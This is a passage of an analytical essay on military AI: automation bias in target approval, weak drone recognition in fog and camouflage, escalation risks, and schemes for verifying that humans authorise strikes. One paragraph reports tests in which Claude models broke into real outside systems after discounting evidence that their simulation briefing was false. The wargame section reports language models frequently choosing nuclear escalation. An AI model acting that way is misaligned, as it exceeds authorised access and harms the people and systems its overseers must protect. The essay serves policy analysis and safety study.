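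Errors are also much more common in most of these tasks than they would be in a useful targeting system, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer who has approved 50 good targets in a row may likewise miss the bad one that follows.

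Holbrook's participants usually gave in to the machine, while the cadets and trainees seldom did. One likely reason is that the cadets and trainees could check the advice against the aircraft or the film. They also had military training, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of checking. But this explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which a reviewer without separate evidence does best by deferring.

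### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The usual practice of relying on automated settings made the error worse.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the crew. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The decision was theirs, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it.

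The F/A-18 was lost in a different way. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready against an apparent ballistic missile, but had not yet decided to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The official American investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Although less trust in the machine might have saved the Tornado, the Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted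 their system more.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known account of hasty approval concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scored how likely people in Gaza were to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. A sample check had already found that about 10% of the people marked had little or no connection to a militant group. At that rate, the whole list would have included about 3,700 such people, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

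The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet targets from Lavender and the Gospel. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. The army told the Post that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had made targeting more accurate.

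Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation when they conclude that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The Post's figures are evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule, but they do not rule it out for some officers, since sources in both accounts describe checks that went little further than the target's sex. Automation bias is also hard to separate from policy here, because an analyst who skips a second source when the rules no longer require one may be following orders rather than trusting a machine too much.

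### The Iran war and the school in Minab

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026, or one every 86 seconds on average. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said that the command had built its targeting system to handle that many targets every day, according to Lyngaas. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper and notes that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

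On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died, according to Lyngaas.

The site had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

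In September, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous officials, that internal Pentagon investigators had blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the site before the attack.

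None of this establishes that AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The Pentagon had not published the investigation by late September, and an outdated record could also have misled officers working without AI. If the officials are right, the clearest problem with AI was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the record was sound. Most of the experiments on targeting test errors of commission, so they provide little evidence of how common this mistake is.

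A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had accomplished nothing for human rights.

### How many errors a reviewer can catch

Human review may improve a list of targets only a little. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the 100 errors lets 70 through. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 good targets, the reviewer approves 925 nominations, and about 7.6% of them are wrong.

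A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can review 180 an hour and finish all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. Longer reviews soon require many more people to finish in the same time.

| Time per nomination | Work for 1,000 nominations | Reviewers needed to finish in one 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
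| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 417 |

A second reviewer may help less than expected. Of 100 errors, 49 get through if two reviewers each catch 30% independently, but 70 get through if they look at the same screen and miss the same errors. A second reviewer at Minab would have gained little by reading the same database, but a recent satellite image could have revealed the school.

The number of nominations matters as much as the quality of review. Suppose an army without the software could nominate only 100 targets, also with 10% wrong, but had time to catch 80% of the errors. It would approve two wrong targets. With the software, it nominates ten times as many targets and approves 35 times as many wrong ones. If the software made fewer mistakes than people, the gap would narrow, but its error rate would have to be about 0.3% to bring wrong approvals back to two with the same hurried review.

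### More time, certified machines or no credit for approval

One response is to give reviewers more time and require separate evidence for each target. This is consistent with both the experiments and the Minab case, but commanders would have to accept fewer strikes or employ many more reviewers. This approach also cannot work for missile defence. Even with separate evidence, sources that agree may all contain the same mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized the snipers and machine-gunners to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI helping to point out contradictions.

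Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany would also limit the number of strikes. They worry that software will lead armies to attack far more lawful targets than they could have found before, so even perfect review would not prevent great destruction. One of their suggestions is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow only strikes on high-value targets when civilians would be harmed.

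The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, drew a different conclusion in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People make poor decisions when rushed and uncertain, so she argued that states should focus less on human control and more on certifying machines. Designers would have to show through rigorous testing that a weapon performs at least as well as people in similar circumstances.

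Certification suits weapons that act too fast for meaningful review, such as ship defences. It works less well for decision-support systems, because a certificate for the software does not cover the data an army later puts into it. Maven could have passed a demanding test that used accurate records and still presented the Minab school as a military site. Engineers could reduce this risk by including outdated and contradictory records in the tests. Someone would also have to decide when conditions had changed so much that the certificate no longer applied.

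Some critics conclude that approval is no safeguard. Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day, and that the people who approve strikes merely lend authority to the algorithm's decisions. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the milder claim that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

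The milder claim is better supported, because even the hurried reviewer in the example above stops 30 wrongful strikes. Removing the approval step without improving the software would therefore lead to more wrongful strikes. But a government that promises a person will approve each strike commits itself to very little unless it also specifies how long that person will have, what evidence they will see, and whether they can reject a target without having to justify the delay.

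Researchers have tested some of the remedies, but seldom in conditions close to war.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| More time | People relied less on an automated system in a face-matching task |
| Explanations from the software | Israeli personnel became more willing to accept its targets; the published summaries do not say whether they caught more errors |
| Training | West Point cadets followed less bad advice than the public, but training may not be the reason |
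| Warnings that the software can be wrong | Australian trainees ignored both good and bad labels; no unwarned group for comparison |
| Making people think before they see the advice | Reduced overreliance in a meal-planning task |
| A second software check | Palantir added one to Maven after Minab; it has reportedly found anomalies, but there is no public count of what it misses |

Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying the meal-planning remedy on life-and-death decisions. Their results give some reason to doubt it would work, because participants had to answer before hearing from the robot and still reversed their answers most of the time. Thinking first may help only if people have something to examine while they think.

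Armies could measure the problem themselves. Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they inspect. A targeting cell could add targets known to be wrong to its reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to prevent strikes on any they approve. Commanders would then learn what share of errors reviewers catch when given 20 seconds, three minutes or half an hour per target, and could set the pace of strikes accordingly.

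## How well autonomous weapons perform and what it costs to refuse them

Opponents of limits on autonomous weapons rely on the claims that machines can identify targets well enough to choose them, and that an army that keeps people in control will lose to one that does not. The first claim also matters to anyone who hopes that machines will fight more humanely than soldiers. Recognition errors matter even where a person approves every strike, because hurried reviewers miss many of them.

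### Why recognition fails outside the trial

A recognition model learns from images that people have labelled. It picks up whatever patterns best predict the labels, which may be the shape of a gun barrel or the muddy field where most of the photographed tanks were standing. It works on new images as long as they resemble the ones it learned from. When they no longer do, engineers call the change "distribution shift", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several forms of it.

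In a covariate shift, the images themselves change, as when engineers train a model on daytime pictures and an army uses it at night. Camouflage has a similar effect, which Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch institute TNO measured in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then scored it on a scale up to 100 that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches lowered the score most, followed by nets. The vehicles remained clearly visible in the photographs, which were mostly close-ups, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

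The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered less than half of the loss. This worked only because they knew which change to prepare for. The test was also small and covered only military vehicles, so it does not show how often a detector would mistake a civilian lorry for a tank.

Weather makes average accuracy misleading. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a spell of weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the data that engineers used to set up a detector. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog, and a tenth of the trial images are foggy. Its average accuracy is

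0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 95%.

A commander who launches 50 drones on a foggy morning gets 60%, and gets it from all 50 at once.

A classifier's matches can also become less reliable when the mix of objects changes, even if the classifier works exactly as before. Suppose it flags 90% of tanks and 1% of civilian vehicles. On a battlefield with 20 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it flags about 18 tanks and one civilian vehicle, so about 95% of the vehicles it flags are tanks. On a road with two tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it flags about two tanks and ten civilian vehicles, and only about 15% of the vehicles it flags are tanks. An army could honestly report the first figure from its trials and then use the weapon on the road. A certificate of accuracy therefore means little without a limit on where the weapon may search.

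### Tanks, fighters and people who surrender

Most people who see a clear photograph of a tank will agree on what it is, so engineers can label training examples reliably. A photograph of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is a fighter. Suppose 70% of the men who carry rifles in a district are fighters, the rest are farmers and guards, and nothing visible distinguishes them. The best possible classifier will call them all fighters and be wrong about 30% of them, and training it on more photographs will not reduce that error. A human observer with the same picture has the same problem, but may be able to wait or ask a unit that knows the village.

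Surrender is even harder for a machine to recognize. A soldier may raise his hands, wave a shirt or lie down beside his weapon, and there is little footage of surrenders to train a system on. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew understood, dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. An autonomous weapon searching for soldiers would have had to interpret his improvised gestures.

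General-purpose AI models can interpret such scenes better than a small classifier, but Transformer notes that they would probably need extensive training on battlefield data first. The driverless taxi company Waymo has collected millions of miles of driving data, but its cars still work only in carefully mapped areas.

These models can also misjudge their situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that they were not, and broke into real outside systems. The tests did not involve weapons, but they support Anthropic's claim that its models are not yet reliable enough to control weapons, because a model might likewise keep acting on a false briefing about a battlefield.

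### What the figures from Ukraine measure

Ukraine provides the best evidence on drones that finish an attack on their own. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike on a warehouse after Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The crew of a Bumblebee drone then marked one side of the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall.

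CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. With it, crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study cautions that precision is not very high, because crews expect a hit within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point.

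A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims more than 70% direct hits, according to DroneXL (2026), but soldiers and technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be true, since a skilled pilot may be more accurate than the software with a clear signal but unable to steer without one.

The technology has spread quickly. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025. By September 2026, a defence source had told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet comes from the same American company as the Bumblebee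 and can fly more than 200 kilometres.

Other figures are less favourable or harder to interpret. *More effective than Shaheds* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that slightly more than 10–12% of Ukraine's long-range drones hit their designated targets. Those drones have to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended airspace, so their hit rate can't be compared with that of short-range strikes. In The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, says that AI detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target, but he does not say how many of its detections are wrong.

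None of these figures measures how often drones attack the wrong object. If a drone locks on to a van and hits it, the strike counts as a success whether the van was carrying shells or civilians. The public sources also contain no data on how often drones mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, how accuracy changes in fog or traffic, or how many strikes hit a target that no person had chosen. The Ukrainian defence ministry lets companies train models on its combat data in a protected environment, but outsiders cannot use that data to check the results.

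Secrecy serves a good military purpose, since an enemy could use a detailed list of a classifier's weaknesses to hide from it. An overall rate of false matches on civilian vehicles would reveal much less. Even armies that buy these products find them hard to compare. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the battlefield AI company The Fourth Law, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks.

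### Lost radio links

The best evidence that autonomy wins battles comes from its use against jamming. But a Bumblebee's crew mark the target before the software takes over, so the Geneva characterisation would not cover the drone when they use it this way. An army could therefore accept strict limits on autonomous weapons and keep this advantage. It can also avoid jamming altogether by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* says about 32% of Ukrainian drones are steered this way.

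The problem is harder at longer ranges, where the link may fail before anyone has seen the target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's description of drones that navigate without satellites by comparing the ground with stored images. On the final approach, they analyse live video to identify military equipment. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if the crew specify only a type of vehicle. Limits on where and when it can attack would reduce its usefulness only slightly, because planners usually know which stretch of road matters.

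Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would mean giving up more military advantage. The journalist David Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI-guided drones began relentlessly striking Russian supply convoys in spring 2026 and may prove decisive. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

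Some military supplies travel in ordinary vans and fuel tankers. Under the ICRC's proposed rule, a person would have to choose each of these vehicles as a target, so a drone that had lost its link to its operator would have to let them pass. That is a real military loss, but civilians drive similar vehicles on the same roads, and in the earlier example 85% of the classifier's matches in this setting were wrong.

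### Speed of defence

Russia can launch hundreds or thousands of drones in a short period, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the average success rate of Ukraine's interceptor drones at 68%. Crews facing an attack that large, or a missile seconds from impact, may have no time to approve each shot.

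Limits on area and target type would reduce the benefit only slightly, because these defences protect a known place from fast objects in the air. Planners would still have to keep airliners out of the zone. A cap on the number of engagements would be a mistake, because an enemy could get past a cap of 20 by sending 21 drones.

The argument from speed does not apply to most attacks on ground targets. If approval takes 30 seconds and a howitzer stays in place for ten minutes, approval takes 5% of the time available to hit it. An army can therefore let machines fire at incoming missiles without letting them choose targets in a town.

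### The number of operators

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes removing them from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central goal. Better guidance provides much of the saving in personnel while leaving the choice of every target to the pilot. If the share of flights that succeed rises from 15% to 75%, a pilot needs about 1.3 flights for each hit instead of 6.7, and can make five times as many hits with the same number of flights. Training is also quicker, taking between 30 minutes and a day.

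Suppose drones also fly themselves to the area, and an operator spends one minute of each 30-minute flight choosing a target. One operator could then handle up to 30 drones in turn, though fewer if several found something at once. An army could reduce the number of operators per drone further only by letting machines choose targets. It could do so even under limits that allow them to target only tanks and artillery.

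A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prevent this saving against infantry, who are a major target. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* attributes 75–85% of casualties in the frontline zone to drones. An army short of pilots would therefore lose something under such a ban. However, fully piloted drones still caused most battlefield wounds in late 2025, according to The New York Times, so armies can fight infantry with drones while people choose the targets.

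### Whether the side with people in control loses

Ukraine's progress in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this claim. CFR credits it mainly to large numbers of cheap, precise drones. But Russia also lost access to the Starlink satellite network that year, and public reports do not distinguish drones that selected targets from drones that only steered themselves. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) tested remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in a modified commercial board game. The results depend on combat statistics the researchers wrote into the rules, so a game like this cannot settle the question either.

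The evidence shows that an army without autonomous guidance is at a serious disadvantage under jamming, but not that any army has lost because people chose the targets. Armies could start to lose for that reason if jamming became so effective that pilots seldom saw a target before losing the link. Russia is moving in the same direction as Ukraine, with on-board target recognition in its Geran and Molniya drones, according to a Ukrainian specialist quoted by The Strategist.

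### How fast systems could escalate

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre assumed that autonomous weapons would work properly most of the time and asked what would happen when they did not. He measured the danger by how much damage a weapon could do after it began to fail and before a person corrected it. An operator who approves each shot can stop after one mistake, but an unsupervised weapon might continue until it ran out of ammunition.

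A software fault does more damage when many weapons run the same software. Suppose a faulty weapon hits a wrong target every ten minutes and its crew take half an hour to notice. One weapon would hit three wrong targets in that time, and 200 weapons with the same fault would hit 600.

Two systems can also escalate when neither is faulty. Defense One (2015) compared the danger to a price war on Amazon. In 2011 two booksellers used software to price the same book about flies. One program charged 1.27 times its competitor's price, and the other charged 0.998 times its competitor's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

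1.27 × 0.998 ≈ 1.27,

and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Something similar could happen between two navies whose drones patrol the same strait. One navy programs its drones to return fire, and the other programs its systems to attack the enemy's launching ship if it loses two drones. A sensor error causes the first shot, and a minute later ships are under attack. Each government knows only that the other has fired, and must decide how to respond before anyone finds the error.

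Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices fall too fast. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and began to recover after an exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such circuit breakers.

A "flash war" may be unlikely. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by an American research organization, judged the commonly feared risks of autonomy to be low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process for controlling force. Governments may also be less inclined to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a person. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. No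 war is known to have started through interactions between autonomous weapons, so the argument that one could rests on analogies and simulations.

### Wargames with people and with language models

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, in order to signal resolve by limiting their own options. RAND suggests that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game cannot establish how often such escalation would happen.

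More recent studies use language models as decision-makers or advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides announced their intentions, which could be lies, and then moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced one side's move with a more violent one, and only that side knew.

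Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, and never chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and no people played the same games for comparison.

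*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. These were single questions with no option to consult allies or seek more information, and the study had no human answers for comparison either.

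The difference from Payne's results is partly one of counting, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. The highest rate that Jensen and his colleagues found for any model was 1.9%. At that rate, a model making 15 independent choices would use them at least once in

1 − 0.981^15 ≈ 25%

of games. Payne's figures are far higher, probably because his models faced opponents who deceived them and positions that kept getting worse.

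*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with people's in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged in later rounds, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. An earlier study of five older models, summarized by Stanford HAI, found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

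Together, the studies show that models' advice depends heavily on the setting and can change when someone asks again. That is a good reason to keep them from making decisions about war, but the findings have little bearing on a drone whose small classifier only looks for tanks.

The most helpful limits against a flash war would make a weapon stop and wait for a person. The price war on Amazon could continue only while both programs kept raising prices, so either bookseller could have ended it by setting a maximum price. Similarly, a navy could let its guns shoot down all incoming missiles automatically but require a person to authorize any attack on the ship that launched them. This would stop the escalation even if the other navy had no such rule, and the first navy would lose only the time it took to decide whether to strike back.

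## How commitments could be verified

Verification means checking from outside whether a state or company is keeping its commitment. A rule that makes weapons wait for a person before striking back can help even if only one side adopts it. Most other limits are more useful if rivals keep them too, so governments want to know whether they could detect a breach.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, set a practical standard for verification that Mittelsteadt (2021) applies to military AI in *AI Verification*. Under this standard, verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that a method that falls short of the standard can still help by leaving potential violators unsure whether they would be caught.

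Nitze's standard suits some breaches better than others. An army that secretly prepared 10,000 drones to fight without operators would gain a real advantage, and its rivals would need to know quickly. A single drone that chose its own victim in a village would not affect the outcome of the war, but the victim's family would want to know how it happened, even years later. A method that detects large-scale preparations quickly may be useless for investigating a single death afterward, and vice versa.

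### Why a drone reveals so little

Nuclear inspectors can measure physical differences between weapons. To check the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, they used a detector that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Autonomy has no comparable physical signature. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and that only the control software differs. Even the software may be largely the same, since a drone that follows a tank after a pilot has marked it must already be able to track one.

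Engineers could also load different software onto a drone the day after inspectors read every line of its code. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that changing software is far quicker and easier than building another missile or enrichment plant.

Few armies would let inspectors read the code, and Türkiye has rejected any interpretation of the September text that would require states to share source code or training data. An article in War on the Rocks argues that solving one AI verification problem can make another worse. More assurance may expose more secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

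The Geneva definition also makes verification harder because it depends on what a system can do. Inspectors enforcing a ban on owning autonomous weapons would have to prove that a drone lacks an ability. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider this virtually impossible for software. A promise about how an army uses its drones is easier to check because each attack can leave evidence.

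The September text does little to help outsiders collect that evidence. The chair's summary of the agreed elements mentions no inspections and no reports to other states. According to the United Nations transcript, he had also cut one paragraph, probably the one on investigating incidents, to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

### Inspecting weapons and control stations

A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest commitment to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points for weapons, and ignore the software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because checking only for nuclear-armed ones would have been harder. But Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones by 2024, and those countries will not give them up.

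Mittelsteadt proposes a narrower inspection of drones. The owner would let inspectors examine only the parts that release the weapon and keep the rest closed, including the operating system. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contain AI and trace where the command to fire can come from. If it can come only from a human operator, AI elsewhere on the drone cannot fire the weapon. Engineers could enforce this by leaving out any physical connection between the closed parts and the parts that release the weapon, or by adding a small program that accepts target coordinates from the closed parts but blocks a command to fire.

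This method would protect most of a drone's secrets and give a fairly clear answer on the day of the inspection. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that armies would probably have to redesign their weapons to allow it. The method also shows only that someone has to press a button, so a drone would pass even if software supplied the coordinates and a soldier pressed the button for whatever appeared.

Inspectors could instead look for specialized AI chips. Mittelsteadt saw this as a first check, and warned that small drones can run AI on ordinary processors. The check has become less useful since 2021, because drones like the Bumblebee need on-board image recognition just to finish an attack that a pilot has started. Finding a suitable chip would not show whether the drone may also choose its own targets.

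Inspectors could detect changes made after they leave by keeping a "hash" of the code, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from it. Changing one character of the code produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code. A device on the drone could regularly send inspectors a new hash to compare. Alternatively, a sensor could detect changes in the radiation that the drone's computer emits as it runs. Mittelsteadt cites research for the Pentagon in which a similar sensor detected malicious software more than 99% of the time, but stray signals from jamming equipment might interfere with it.

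Both methods show that the software has changed, but not what the change does. Armies have good reasons to update drones often, since the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming. If an army had 50 types of drone and updated each monthly, inspectors would receive 600 alerts a year, and nearly all of them might be for harmless updates. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a harmless update just before a conflict could convince other states that the country making it was breaking the agreement.

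Counting control stations and trained operators would be less intrusive. Suppose an army has 200 operators and each can direct five drones at once. If 5,000 of its drones attacked moving vehicles in the same few minutes, that would suggest that operators weren't directing many of them, since they could direct only 1,000 at once. The count would be much less useful for judging attacks on buildings, because planners could have chosen each building the day before.

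Lamberth and Scharre also consider restricting the supply of advanced chips. That could limit who trains the largest AI models, but running a trained model takes far less computing power. A small classifier that recognizes tanks takes little computing power even to train, so chip controls would not restrain most drones.

### Sealed records of each engagement

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their scheme is still the most detailed one for showing that a person ordered a strike. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that supports a ban.

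Suppose a pilot marks a tank as a target. The control station saves the video on the pilot's screen, a view of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the pilot and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record, and a separate device computes a hash of it and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may examine how it works. Inspectors from an international organization periodically collect the hashes, from which they can learn nothing about the attack.

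A second glass box on the drone logs when the weapon fires and stores the hash that the control station sends. If the drone fired before the time on the pilot's command, the command cannot have caused the shot. When someone questions a strike, the organization asks the army for the record and recomputes its hash. If it matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the record since the army sealed it.

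Altmann suggests opening the records of an attack some months later, when they no longer help the enemy, but not much more than a year later. The organization could choose attacks at random or follow up a particular suspicion.

The scheme would require armies to reveal much less than a software inspection would. It also relies mostly on existing technology, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. It can work for a drone that loses its radio link near the target, as long as the pilot chose the target and the drone received the hash before the link failed. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone but less so for one that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. Such a drone would have to send its data to the control station before it hit the target. Altmann accepts that researchers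 still need to work out the rules for this and study how states might cheat.

A matching hash does not prove that the record was accurate or that the pilot understood what was on the screen. The delay is also a weakness, because a record that inspectors open after a year fails Nitze's test in a war that lasts two months. If a government had promised to keep a person in the loop only as long as its enemy did, it would have to judge the enemy's conduct long before it saw any records. The scheme is therefore more useful for establishing responsibility after a war than for reassuring an enemy during one.

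A government could still open a record early, which might help after an accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. If a drone hit a school by mistake today, its owner could release the sealed record to show that the pilot had marked a different building. The enemy might not believe it, but a mediator could check the record against its hash.

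Similar records could cover officers who approve targets that software has proposed. They would show how long an officer looked at each target and what evidence was on the screen. If a government had promised at least ten minutes and two separate sources for every target, inspectors could check both.

Altmann adds that states could start before any treaty exists if a trusted intermediary held the hashes. A single government could therefore support its own public commitment by depositing its hashes with, for example, a neutral country.

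### How many records to open

Inspectors would not need to open every record. Suppose 2% of engagements break the rule and inspectors open 100 records at random. The chance that they find at least one breach is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

With 150 records, the chance rises to 95%. These figures are almost the same whether the army carried out 5,000 attacks or 50,000.

Rarer breaches require much larger samples. If only 0.2% of engagements break the rule, inspectors who check 150 random records have about a 26% chance of finding a breach, and they would need to check about 1,500 to reach 95%. Random checks can therefore expose a common practice but will usually miss an isolated breach. Inspectors need a complaint that identifies the relevant record to find one.

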